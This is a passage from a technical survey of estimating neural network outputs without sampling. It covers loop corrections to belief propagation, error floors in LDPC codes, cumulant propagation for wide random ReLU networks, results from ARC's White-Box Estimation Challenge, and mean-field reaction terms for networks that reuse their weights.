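| 10 spins, t = 0.5 | 1.001 | 0.1% too low | 0.501 | 0.5 |
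| 3 spins, t = −0.5 | 0.875 | 14% too high | −0.286 | −0.5 |

In the last row, each pair of spins tends to differ, but three two-valued variables can't all differ from one another. Physicists call such a loop *frustrated*. The direct link between two spins pushes them to differ, while the path through the third pushes them to agree. Frustration hurts BP much more as the interaction gets stronger. At t = 0.9, BP's Z for the triangle is 42% too low, and it can never fall below half the true value. At t = −0.9, it is 3.7 times the true value, and this ratio grows without limit as t approaches −1. Knoll similarly found, on a wider range of graphs, that BP does worse with strong interactions between pairs and better with strong biases on single variables.

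The same multiplication along a path happens in the circuit with the shared bit. The correlation of x₁ with each of a and b is about 0.58, and the product of these two correlations, 1/3, is exactly the correlation of a with b. Each further step before the paths meet would multiply this by another factor below 1. So with a single loop, an input shared one layer back causes a larger error than one shared ten layers back. This is less certain with many loops, because the number of loops can grow with length as fast as the effect of each one shrinks.

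### Treating a whole loop as one piece

*Generalised BP* passes messages between overlapping groups of variables, called regions. The user chooses regions so that every interaction lies inside at least one, then adds all the overlaps between regions, the overlaps of those overlaps, and so on. Each region gets a counting number, which prevents double counting. The largest regions get 1, and an overlap gets 1 minus the sum of the numbers of all regions that contain it. The regions exchange messages until overlapping regions give the same probabilities for the variables they share. The estimate of ln Z is the sum over regions of ln Z_r times the region's counting number, where Z_r is the region's own total weight. Ordinary BP is the case with one region per interaction. For a triangle of spins, one region containing all three gives the exact answer because it sums over all eight settings.

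*Contracting Tensor Networks with Generalized Belief Propagation* (Tindall, Sommers and Kappen, 2026) applies the method to tensor networks, which are sums of products of tables that share indices, much like the Z of a factor graph. One test estimated the entropy per spin on a large lattice made entirely of frustrated triangles. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of settings, divided by the number of spins, so it can't be negative. At β = 3, BP's formula gives about −1.33. Generalised BP gives 0.310 with regions built from single triangles and 0.321 with larger regions, which is within 1% of the exact value. Another test counted independent sets, meaning sets of nodes with no two joined, on irregular flat graphs. Generalised BP's error was roughly a thousand times smaller than BP's and did not grow with the size of the graph.

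The amount of computation generally grows exponentially with the size of the regions. For a square lattice of ordinary tables with χ values per index, Tindall and colleagues found that an update takes about χ⁴ steps, the same as for BP. For tables that describe a quantum state, the number of steps rises from χ⁵ with BP to χ⁷, and on a cubic lattice from χ⁷ to χ¹⁰. Larger regions usually improve the answer but aren't guaranteed to, and they can stop the messages from converging. The method also often failed to converge when many of the tables' entries were negative.

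*Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) gives a method that avoids choosing regions by hand. Each node has a neighbourhood made up of its neighbours and every path of at most r steps between them. The node receives messages from everything in its neighbourhood, each calculated as if the connections inside the neighbourhood were absent. The method sums over all settings of the variables in the neighbourhood, so it accounts fully for the loops there. With r = 0 this is ordinary BP, with r = 1 it handles triangles correctly, and with r = 2 it also handles loops of four. The method is exact if any longer loops in the network can be built out of shorter ones. *Message passing on networks with loops* (2019) introduced the approach for simpler problems.

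On an artificial network of 9,447 nodes with many short loops, r = 1 gave most of the improvement over BP, and r = 2 was about 100 times faster than direct simulation. On a map of a power grid, Kirkley and colleagues needed r = 3 or 4 to come close to the simulated results. A neighbourhood of k two-valued variables has 2ᵏ settings, so for large neighbourhoods they replaced the full sum with random sampling. ARC could not use random sampling in a mechanistic estimate.

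Bouttier and colleagues keep belief propagation's small messages and multiply them by correction factors. They fit these factors either to exact answers on small graphs or with a rule that reduces redundancy between messages. One factor controls how much a variable subtracts of the message coming back along a line. In a forward pass, the messages coming back carry no information, so this correction would have no effect.

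### Adding the missing loops back

BP's answer can also serve as the first term of a series. *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (2026) credits Chertkov and Chernyak with the *loop series*, in which the exact Z equals BP's value multiplied by a sum over loops. As with the ring, one splits each connection into the part that BP's messages describe and a remainder, then multiplies everything out. The BP equations make every term with a loose end vanish, so only closed structures remain, including simple rings, figures of eight and collections of separate loops. Summing all of them is generally infeasible because computing Z exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

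Stopping the series early also works poorly for large systems, as Midha and Zhang (2025) explain in *Beyond Belief Propagation*. Suppose a system has N sites and each site adds one short loop with a contribution of 0.01. The correct change in ln Z is then about 0.01 per site. Keeping only the single-loop terms multiplies Z by 1 + 0.01N, so ln Z changes by ln(1 + 0.01N)/N per site. That is 0.007 for N = 100, but only 0.000009 for a million sites. The rest of the correction comes from terms with two or more separate loops, and there are far too many of those to list.

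Because the loop series does not generally converge quickly, Midha and Zhang expand ln Z instead of Z, which leaves only connected clusters of loops. They proved that this *cluster expansion* converges if a loop with ℓ connections contributes at most e^(−cℓ), where c exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the largest number of connections at any node. The error per site then shrinks exponentially with the size of the largest cluster included. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of sites and exponentially with cluster size. *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation* (2026) uses the same expansion for the same reason.

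On a square lattice of spins with a known exact solution, the cluster expansion improved quickly at high temperatures and much more slowly at low ones. Its accuracy did not depend on lattice size, whereas the loop series became less accurate as the lattice grew. The loop contributions were largest at β ≈ 0.347, where BP predicts that the lattice becomes magnetic. The real transition is at β ≈ 0.441.

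*Belief Propagation and Tensor Network Expansions for Many-Body Quantum Systems* (Midha, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from Z to the average of a local quantity. Only clusters that touch the place of measurement matter, and some of them may now have a loose end there. A neural network would need this version because, with the output free, the true Z and BP's Z are both 1, so the marginals have errors to correct but Z does not. In the circuit with the shared bit, the only correction to the mean of c is the missing 1/16, which comes from the loop through x₁, a and b with its loose end at c. The paper also proves that the condition on loops forces correlations to decay exponentially with distance, so no such expansion can meet the condition where they do not.

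### Error floors

The best-studied damage from short loops is in error-correcting codes. A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code protects a message by requiring that certain small sets of bits each contain an even number of ones. The receiver runs belief propagation (BP) on a noisy copy to work out which bits the sender transmitted.

Engineers predict how well belief propagation (BP) decoding works by assuming that the messages arriving at each bit are independent. *Modern Coding Theory* (Montanari and Urbanke, 2007) explains the justification, which is that in a long random code, almost every bit's surroundings form a tree out to a distance of about ½ log N / log c. Here N is the number of bits and c is the factor by which the surroundings grow at each step. If every bit is in three checks and every check covers six bits, c is 10. The distance in a code of a million bits is then only about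 three steps, yet decoders often run for many more rounds than that. The theory is exact for any fixed number of rounds as the code becomes infinitely long, and it gives a noise threshold below which BP corrects nearly all errors.

Real codes follow this prediction at first. As the channel improves past the threshold, the error rate drops steeply, in what *LDPC Code Density Evolution in the Error Floor Region* (2014) calls the waterfall region. The error-rate curve then flattens into an *error floor*, which the paper attributes largely to trapping sets, small groups of bits in the code's graph that have many checks in common. If two bits in the same check are both wrong, the check still comes out even, so it reinforces both errors. BP then passes the mistake around the group and treats it as new evidence each time it returns.

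A rough calculation shows why such groups cause most of the rare failures. Suppose a code contains 100 groups of five bits, and decoding fails whenever noise flips all five bits of one group. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.01, about 100 × 0.01⁵ = 10⁻⁸ of blocks fail this way. Halving that probability reduces the failure rate only 32-fold. Failures that require errors across a large part of the block become negligible much sooner as the noise falls. The groups have almost no effect on the average number of wrong bits.

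Error floors are often too low to measure directly. According to *Error Floor Approximation for LDPC Codes in the AWGN Channel* (2012), ordinary simulation can measure failure rates down to about one block in 10⁸, and special hardware can reach about one in 10¹⁰. Richardson's method, which combines theory with much less simulation, reaches rates several orders of magnitude lower. Its predictions are accurate if the trapping sets are already known, but these are hard to find. Even approximating the size of the smallest one is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it for every code.

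Codes with very short loops tend to have high error floors, but not every short loop contributes to them. *Eliminating Trapping Sets in Low-Density Parity Check Codes* (2008) notes that a small number of likely error events determine the decoder's performance. It therefore argues that removing trapping sets is better than removing short loops in general.

Decoding is a problem with fixed outputs, so error floors are evidence about forward estimates only by analogy. But a forward estimate can fail in the same way. Suppose each of ten units is true if its own input is true, which has probability 1/4, or if a shared fault occurs, which has probability 1 in 10,000. Treating the units as independent leaves the average number of true units at about 2.5 and changes the probability of each possible number by less than 0.001. Yet the probability that all ten are true is about 10⁻⁴, and assuming independence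 gives about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low.

Tracking covariances barely helps in this example. Each pair of units has a correlation of only 0.0003, and including it raises the estimate from 0.96 to 1.00 in a million. Nearly all of the missing probability comes from the higher cumulants. Conditioning on the fault gives the exact answer from two cases, but only someone who knows about the fault would think to do it. Good performance by a mechanistic estimate on a network's average output is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on rare outputs.

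### Where a neural network has strong short loops

The loop-correction studies above tested magnets, ice, a power grid and quantum states, but not the forward pass of a neural network. The claims below are inferences from the shape of a network's factor graph, supported by small calculations.

Sparse circuits, in which each unit depends on only a few others, are the clearest candidates for large errors. Suppose two units each add up k independent inputs of equal variance, with weights of equal size, and share one input. The correlation between their sums is 1/k in size, or 0.5 for k = 2. If a later unit combines the two, as c does in the first example, BP makes a large error.

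Two units that detect almost the same feature are a more extreme case. If each is active with probability 0.01, and one is nearly always active when the other is, both are active about 1% of the time, whereas assuming independence gives 0.01%. The loop may pass through many shared inputs at once, and the units' agreement makes it strong.

Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, also create short loops, because the input reaches the sum by two routes. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the block computes ReLU(−x). The sum x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), which has a variance of 0.34. Treating the two terms as independent gives 1.34, about four times the true value. The estimated mean of the sum is still correct, but the error in the variance causes an error in the mean after the next nonlinear operation. In units that multiply two functions of the same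 input, the estimated mean of the product is already wrong. Reusing a weight is a different problem, because it can make units dependent even when they share no input.

Fully connected layers have far more loops, but most are weak. When two units have independent random weights on the same n inputs, their sums typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for n = 1,000. Each input contributes only about 1/n to the correlation, with a random sign, so the contributions largely cancel.

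Generalised BP or conditioning on a few shared inputs should be computationally feasible for sparse circuits, because the regions are small. These methods would not work in the same form on a wide layer. A single unit with 1,000 two-valued inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ input settings, and every region that contains the unit's interaction would have to cover all of these settings.

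## Wide networks with random weights

Treating the neurons in a wide layer with random weights as independent gives a good first estimate, because the effects of the layer's loops largely cancel. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues built an algorithm that adds corrections to this estimate order by order and can match sampling with about a thousandth of the computation. It works best on shallow networks, and a public contest later that year tested how such methods perform as depth increases.

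### Why so many loops do so little harm

Let x_j be the outputs of one layer of n neurons. The next layer's neuron i receives z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j and then applies the nonlinear operation. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, so each is roughly 1/√n in size. So is the covariance of any two different neurons, but there are about n² of these covariances and all of them affect the variance of z_i:

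Var(z_i) = Σ_j W_ij² Var(x_j) + Σ_{j≠k} W_ij W_ik Cov(x_j, x_k).

The first sum has n positive terms of about 1/n each, so its total is about 1 at any width. Each term in the second sum is about 1/n × 1/√n = n^(−3/2) in size. Its sign is random, because this layer's weights are independent of everything that came before. The sum of m terms with random signs is only about √m times as large as one term, so the n² terms here total about n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n in size. At n = 1,024 that is about 3% of the variance. If all the terms had the same sign, their total would be about √n = 32 in size, far larger than the first sum.

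Ignoring all covariances between neurons therefore causes an error of about 1/√n in the variance and a similar error in the mean after the nonlinear operation. The squared error is about 1/n, as for an average over n random inputs. By Wu and colleagues' count of operations, a forward pass that tracks the means and one average variance takes about as much arithmetic as two ordinary runs of the network. Physicists invented the cavity method for a similar system, a model magnet in which every atom interacts weakly with every other.

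The same counting gives the size of the higher cumulants. If the x_j are independent, the cumulant of r different neurons in the next layer is a sum of n terms. Each term contains a product of r weights, so its size is about n^(−r/2). With random signs, the sum is about n^((1−r)/2). When the neurons repeat in pairs, as in κ(z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂), every weight appears squared, so the signs can't cancel and the sum is larger, at about n^(1−r/2). Wu and colleagues prove bounds of these sizes for every layer if the nonlinear operation is a polynomial and the depth is fixed.

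| Cumulant | Typical size | At n = 1,024, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | n^(−1/2) | 0.03 |
| Third order, three different neurons | n^(−1) | 0.001 |
| Fourth order, two neurons twice each | n^(−1) | 0.001 |
| Fourth order, four different neurons | n^(−3/2) | 0.00003 |

The inputs to each layer of a wide network with random weights are nearly Gaussian because their higher cumulants are small. The low-order cumulants describe most of the remaining deviation from a Gaussian.

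### Carrying cumulants through a layer

Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes a maximum order K and starts from the input distribution, in which every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. It then performs two steps for each layer.

After multiplication by the weights, a third-order cumulant of the new values, for instance, is

κ(z_a, z_b, z_c) = Σ_{j,k,l} W_aj W_bk W_cl κ(x_j, x_k, x_l).

For cumulants of order r this takes about n^(r+1) operations, if one multiplies in the weight matrix one index at a time.

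For the nonlinear operation φ, Wu and colleagues use a series in the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Any two different members of this family have a product that averages to zero when z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For such a z,

φ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + (a₂/2)(z² − 1) + (a₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …, where a_k is the average of φ(z) times the k-th polynomial.

For ReLU the coefficients are a₀ = 0.399, a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.399 and a₃ = 0. Neurons with other means and variances have other coefficients, so the algorithm makes a separate expansion for each neuron. The series is useful because it gives the covariance of two outputs directly. If z_i and z_j are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is c, then for ReLU

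Cov(φ(z_i), φ(z_j)) = Σ_{k≥1} a_k² cᵏ/k! ≈ 0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

With c = 0.03, a typical value for two different neurons in a wide layer, the second term is about 1% of the first, so keeping only the first is enough. But for a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25, while the true variance of the output is 0.341. This 27% error is the same at every width.

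To avoid it, Wu and colleagues use *power cumulants*, which replace a repeated neuron by a power of that neuron. The variance of φ(z_i) is the average of φ(z_i)² minus the square of the average of φ(z_i). Both averages involve a single Gaussian variable, and for ReLU they have exact formulas. At third order,

κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X]Cov(X, Y),

so the algorithm expands φ² as well as φ and never has to truncate a series in which c is 1.

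For K = 2, the algorithm starts each layer by replacing the mean vector μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. It then treats each z_i as Gaussian and calculates the exact mean and variance of φ(z_i). Finally, it multiplies the covariance of each pair of different neurons by p_i p_j, where for ReLU p_i is the probability that neuron i is active (z_i > 0). After the last layer, it returns the means.

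Higher orders use a general formula that sums over all the connected ways of joining the neurons through cumulants. Wu and colleagues note that these connected arrangements are essentially the diagrams of a cluster expansion in statistical physics, extended to allow joins between more than two points. The loop corrections to belief propagation also use a cluster expansion, but its clusters consist of loops in the factor graph.

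Odd values of K need one more adjustment. A third-order method, for example, must also account for the paired fourth-order cumulants in the table, because they are as large as the third-order ones. The algorithm tracks only the total of these paired cumulants, as one number per layer. This is enough because every neuron in the next layer mixes them all with random weights.

### The two theorems

The theorems concern the error averaged over random networks. Let G be the estimator, M the network with weights θ, and ε the tolerance. Both theorems state that for every output i

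E_θ[(G(θ, ε)_i − E_x[M_θ(x)]_i)²] = O(ε²),

which means that the left side is at most some constant times ε² as the width grows. They differ in the time that G needs.

| Method | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² | output variance stays bounded |
| Basic algorithm | n²/ε² | fixed depth, polynomial φ, independent Gaussian weights, ε no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n |
| Factorised algorithm | n/ε² | the same, and ε² at most about 1/n² |

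Sampling to a squared error of ε² takes 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. When ε² equals n^(−K), this comes to about n^(K+2) operations, while the basic algorithm needs about n^(K+1), so it is faster by a factor of n. If the tolerance is slightly stricter, the algorithm has to go up a whole order, which takes n times longer and cancels the gain. The factorised version stores the largest table of cumulants as products of smaller tables, which saves another factor of n from the third order up without changing the estimate.

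ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs extend to general nonlinear operations with more work. The theorems are also weaker in one respect than the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to succeed on every network with the help of advice. The estimator in the theorems gets no advice, and it could have large errors on a small fraction of the random networks.

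### Experiments with random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds for each setting. They computed the reference values from about 17 billion (2³⁴) random inputs and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With 8, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Two other nonlinear operations, GELU and tanh, gave similar results to ReLU. When computation was measured in seconds rather than operations, the algorithm still outperformed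 sampling with 2 hidden layers but generally did worse, largely because the code was not optimised.

With 4 hidden layers, the squared error fell as n^(−K) once the network was wide enough, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks the error was large, and raising K could make it larger.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also tested its method without the two adjustments, power cumulants and the extra total for odd K. At every order tested, the error then stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. This version still tracked dependence between different neurons, but its estimates of how much each neuron varies were wrong. Mean propagation makes the same mistake when it treats z₂² as a product of two independent quantities. The adjustments were not part of cumulant propagation as ARC described it in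 2022. According to the paper, ARC found them only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare outputs. They replaced the last ReLU of a network with 4 hidden layers by a threshold that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. They ran the factorised algorithm at K = 3 on 205 random networks, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For probabilities near 2 in a million, 100 times below what that many samples can detect, its typical error was under 30%. It outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

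Most of the advantage came from estimating the third cumulant. Estimating only the mean and variance of the threshold's input and assuming a Gaussian shape did clearly worse, though it still beat plain sampling. The shape matters more here than for an average. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. To first order, a third cumulant of 0.1 raises this probability by about 44% but leaves the average of a ReLU unchanged, because the ReLU's third Hermite coefficient, a₃, is 0.

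The estimates are differentiable, so they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest that the algorithm's guarantees weaken once training changes the weights. Its errors are also systematic, whereas sampling errors partly cancel from one training step to the next.

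### Why depth favours sampling

The theorems treat depth as a constant. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where c_K depends only on K. At width 256, the measured error grew roughly as L^K in the deeper networks, because dependence between neurons builds up from layer to layer. At that rate, going from 8 to 32 layers should multiply the error by 64 at the third order and by 256 at the fourth. The relative squared error of sampling is 1/N for N runs at any depth.

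Combining this with the operation counts gives a rough rule. The factorised algorithm takes about L²n^K operations, and a single run of the network takes about Ln². Sampling with the same computation can therefore afford about Ln^(K−2) runs. Dividing sampling's error by the conjectured error of the algorithm gives

advantage over sampling ≈ n²/L^(K+1), for K of 3 or more.

This ignores all constants, so only the trend means anything, but it agrees with the experiments above.

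| Width and hidden layers | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 wide, 2 deep | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 256 wide, 4 deep | 256 | 64 |
| 256 wide, 8 deep | 16 | 2 |
| 256 wide, 32 deep | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 1,024 wide, 16 deep | 16 | 1 |

Each extra order divides the advantage by the depth. In a shallow network this is a small loss in exchange for more accuracy, but in a deep one a larger computing budget helps sampling much more than it helps cumulant propagation. The last two rows describe the networks that ARC chose for the two main phases of its contest.

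### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd launched the contest in May 2026. Each entry received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of every neuron. According to AIcrowd, entrants could use any method, including sampling. The score was the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum share of 10% in the main phases. Lower scores were better. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

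The warm-up round used networks 256 wide with 8 hidden layers. Its best entries seemed to the organisers to combine the third-order algorithm with learned networks that adjusted the estimates. Phase 1 kept the width at 256 and raised the depth to 32. Its best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

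Participants' own reports support this. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one team started with covariance propagation and ended with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. The tuned method in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, which carries means and other moments forward, scored worse than plain sampling, as did the cumulant method in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*.

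| Entry at width 256 with 32 layers | Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| skye_nygaard | fixed set of inputs | 1.55 |
| Contest's reference | plain sampling | 6.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | tuned moment propagation | 9.97 |
| Team Puffi | modified cumulant propagation | about 16.5 |

The most detailed survey of these entries is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), wrote with the help of a language model. He or she reports that Team Puffi's method had 77% less error at layer 32 than the ordinary third-order algorithm, so the ordinary algorithm would have been even further behind. Team Puffi also found that error grows with depth to the power of 2.69 for the third-order algorithm and 4.13 for the fourth-order one, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4.

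The same team's hybrid method scored much better, at 0.91 × 10⁻⁷. It ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, then corrected the final average using a propagated estimate at layer 9, where propagation is still accurate. The correction reduced the error by about 18%.

The published entries are not a fair sample of the field. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a participant who found 864 submissions that scored better than theirs, nearly all undocumented. The entry leading the public board in August scored about 0.18 × 10⁻⁷, and its method was unpublished. The organisers' statement that the best methods tended to use sampling is therefore better evidence than the individual reports.

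### Accumulated error and the effect of width

A Gaussian description of each layer can give good results at 32 layers if the means and covariances are correct. According to jamesrahenry, a participant called trim_qewas gave a propagation method the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know. The method then scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, good enough for about fifth place. In the same participant's measurements, 95% of the error at each step was carried over from the step before. Each approximation adds a small error, and these errors accumulate over the 32 layers because later layers don't remove them.

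For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which reduced L/n by a factor of eight. They said they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, the participant 504aldo published a third-order method that ranked about tenth on the public board in September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 200 times worse.

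In the post, which 504aldo wrote with a language model's help, ARC's example of covariance propagation had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced this nearly 90-fold, and a rough treatment of the fourth order, with constants fitted on eight networks, halved the remaining error.

The original factorised algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. As 504aldo explains, every ReLU layer creates new third-order dependence, and the algorithm stores each layer's contribution separately and carries it through all later layers, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. Dropping the older layers' contributions raised the error 6-fold to about 50-fold, depending on the test, so dependence created early in the network still matters at the end.

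Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prize ranking comes from a new run on unseen networks, so the public scores are provisional. In September, 504aldo did not know what methods the leading entries used.

Phase 2 changed the width, depth and budget together, so comparing the phases can't separate their effects. An experiment by jamesrahenry separates them better by comparing a simple propagation method with plain sampling at seven depths and five widths, giving each method as much compute as 2n sample runs. At 12 layers, propagation outperformed sampling at every width. Sampling caught up before 24 layers at width 64, at about 32 layers at width 256, and at 48 layers or more at width 1,024.

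The two methods were therefore about equal at width 256 and 32 layers, although sampling clearly won Phase 1 with networks of the same shape. The difference is probably due to the budget, which allowed about 500 sample runs at this width in the experiment, compared with about 65,000 in Phase 1. Sampling becomes more accurate with every extra run, but a propagation method can use extra computation only by tracking more cumulants, and the error of the higher orders grows faster with depth.

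### Cases that remain open

Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks of unlimited depth. If the depth L grows in proportion to the width n, L/n stays constant and the conjectured error no longer falls as the network gets larger. Wu and colleagues believe an algorithm exists whose error doesn't grow with depth, but they have not found one.

The problem is open for narrow networks for a different reason. At a fixed width, sampling can reach any accuracy if it runs for long enough. Cumulant propagation can improve only by raising K, and its error may not keep falling as K rises, because the constant c_K may grow faster than (L/n)^K shrinks. Higher orders sometimes did worse in the tests on small widths, which suggests that this is a real obstacle.

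The third open case is weights that are not independent or not Gaussian. The cancellation at the start of this section requires each layer's weights to be independent of the covariances they multiply. Suppose a network has two linear layers, where the first has random weights and one neuron in the second has weights aligned with the direction in which the first layer's outputs vary most. By a standard result on large random matrices, this neuron has about four times the variance that independence predicts, and making the network wider does not reduce the error. Training can produce such alignment because it adjusts each layer's weights to the outputs of the layers before it. ARC compares estimates for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the estimate after each step of training to the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

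## Weights used more than once

Even without training, a signal can come to depend on a network's weights if the network uses the same random matrix more than once. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, apply the same weights at every step. Some autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, compress with a matrix and reconstruct with its transpose. In physicists' models of magnets, any two spins influence each other with the same weight. In each case, the signal already depends on the weights when they are applied again, so terms with random signs that cancel in a feedforward network may no longer cancel.

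### How the dependence arises

Let W be an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and let x be a signal whose entries have a mean square of 1. Calculating h = Wx reveals something about W. By a standard result for Gaussian matrices, we can then write

W = h xᵀ/|x|² + W̃,

where W̃ is a new random matrix, independent of h, that sends x to zero. If the network later multiplies another signal u by W or by its transpose, the results are

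Wu = h (x·u)/|x|² + W̃u,

Wᵀu = x (h·u)/|x|² + W̃ᵀu.

Applying W again, this time to u, adds a multiple of h to the result. The entries of h are Gaussian, so the new signal can still be Gaussian, with a correlation to h that depends on how much u overlaps with x. Applying the transpose violates the independence assumption more seriously because it brings back x itself. For example, if u = h, the result WᵀWx is x plus random noise of the same size, and its mean square is 2. If an independent matrix replaced Wᵀ, the mean square would be 1 and the result would be uncorrelated with x.

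A symmetric matrix is its own transpose, so every second use brings back part of an earlier signal. Standard results on random matrices give the mean square in a wide network with no nonlinear operation:

| Multiplications | Fresh matrices, or one W with independent entries | Symmetric W, or W alternating with Wᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 |

The excess comes from the covariances that cancel in feedforward networks. Suppose independent inputs of variance 1 pass twice through a symmetric W. After the first step, units j and k have covariance Σ_l W_jl W_kl, which includes the term W_ji W_ki, equal to W_ij W_ik by symmetry. In the variance of unit i after the second step, this covariance is multiplied by W_ij W_ik, so the term becomes a square. Each square is about 1/n² and always positive, and there are about n² of them, so together they add about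 1.

A forward pass of marginals ignores these covariances and gives a variance of 1 after two steps, which is half the true value at any width. BP makes the same error when the network's steps are laid out as layers. Covariance propagation is exact in this linear example because it computes WΣWᵀ with the actual weights.

### The reaction term

Physicists met this problem in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a network of n spins in which every pair has a random symmetric weight J_ij of mean 0 and variance 1/n. A setting of the spins has probability proportional to exp(β Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + β Σ_i h_i s_i), where h_i is an outside field on spin i. *Naive mean field* estimates the mean m_i of each spin by replacing its neighbours with their means:

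m_i = tanh(β[h_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j]).

The mean of spin j, m_j, already includes the influence of spin i. That influence is J_ij m_i, and it shifts m_j by about β(1 − m_j²)J_ij m_i. This shift then acts back on spin i, multiplied by J_ij a second time, so the returning influence is proportional to J_ij² and has the same sign for every neighbour.

The cavity method removes spin i and asks what field its neighbours would produce without it. That means subtracting the returning influence:

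m_i = tanh(β[h_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j − β m_i Σ_j J_ij²(1 − m_j²)]).

This is the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equation of 1977, and the last sum is the *reaction term*. The field without spin i also has approximately Gaussian fluctuations, but their spread favours neither value of s_i, so only the field's mean matters.

Suppose β = 0.4 and a field of 0.1 acts on only one spin. Flipping all the spins together doesn't change their interactions, so the other spins don't bias this one towards either value. Its exact mean is therefore tanh(0.04), or about 0.040. In a large network, the naive equations give 0.050, which is 25% too high, and the TAP equations give 0.040. With no outside field, the naive equations predict that the spins take on preferred directions once β exceeds 0.5, while the TAP equations correctly put this change at β = 1. Above β = 1, the distribution splits into clusters, and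 the simple cavity method fails for a different reason.

The right reaction term depends on how the weights were made. *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (Mézard, 2017) derives this term from belief propagation (BP) for a network that stores P patterns of ±1 in N neurons. The weight between two neurons is J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, where ξ_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ. The derivation adds one hidden variable per pattern, connected to neuron i by the weight ξ_i^μ/√N. BP uses this weight in both directions, so its sign cancels and the small corrections from all the patterns add up.

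In the resulting TAP equation, the amount subtracted inside the tanh is

αβ²(1 − q) m_i / (1 − β(1 − q)),

where α = P/N and q is the average of m_i². Independent symmetric weights of the same size would give only the numerator. At β = 0.5 and q = 0, the correct term is therefore twice as large. The weights J_ij look random one at a time, but they all come from the same patterns. Mézard also shows that the term changes again if the patterns themselves are combinations of shared features. An estimator that had only the sizes of the weights would get it wrong, so this is a natural candidate for advice.

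### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) turns equations like these into an algorithm. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) describes the kind of problem it solves, which has N unknown numbers and P constraints, each involving a random weighted sum of all the unknowns. Examples include learning the weights of a single neuron and reconstructing a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. BP needs about 2NP messages for such a problem, or 2 million if N and P are both 1,000. With reaction terms, AMP can instead keep one quantity per unknown and one per constraint, or 2,000 in all.

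For a symmetric matrix W, the simplest version is

x^(t+1) = W f(x^t) − b_t f(x^(t−1)), where b_t is the average of f′ over the entries of x^t.

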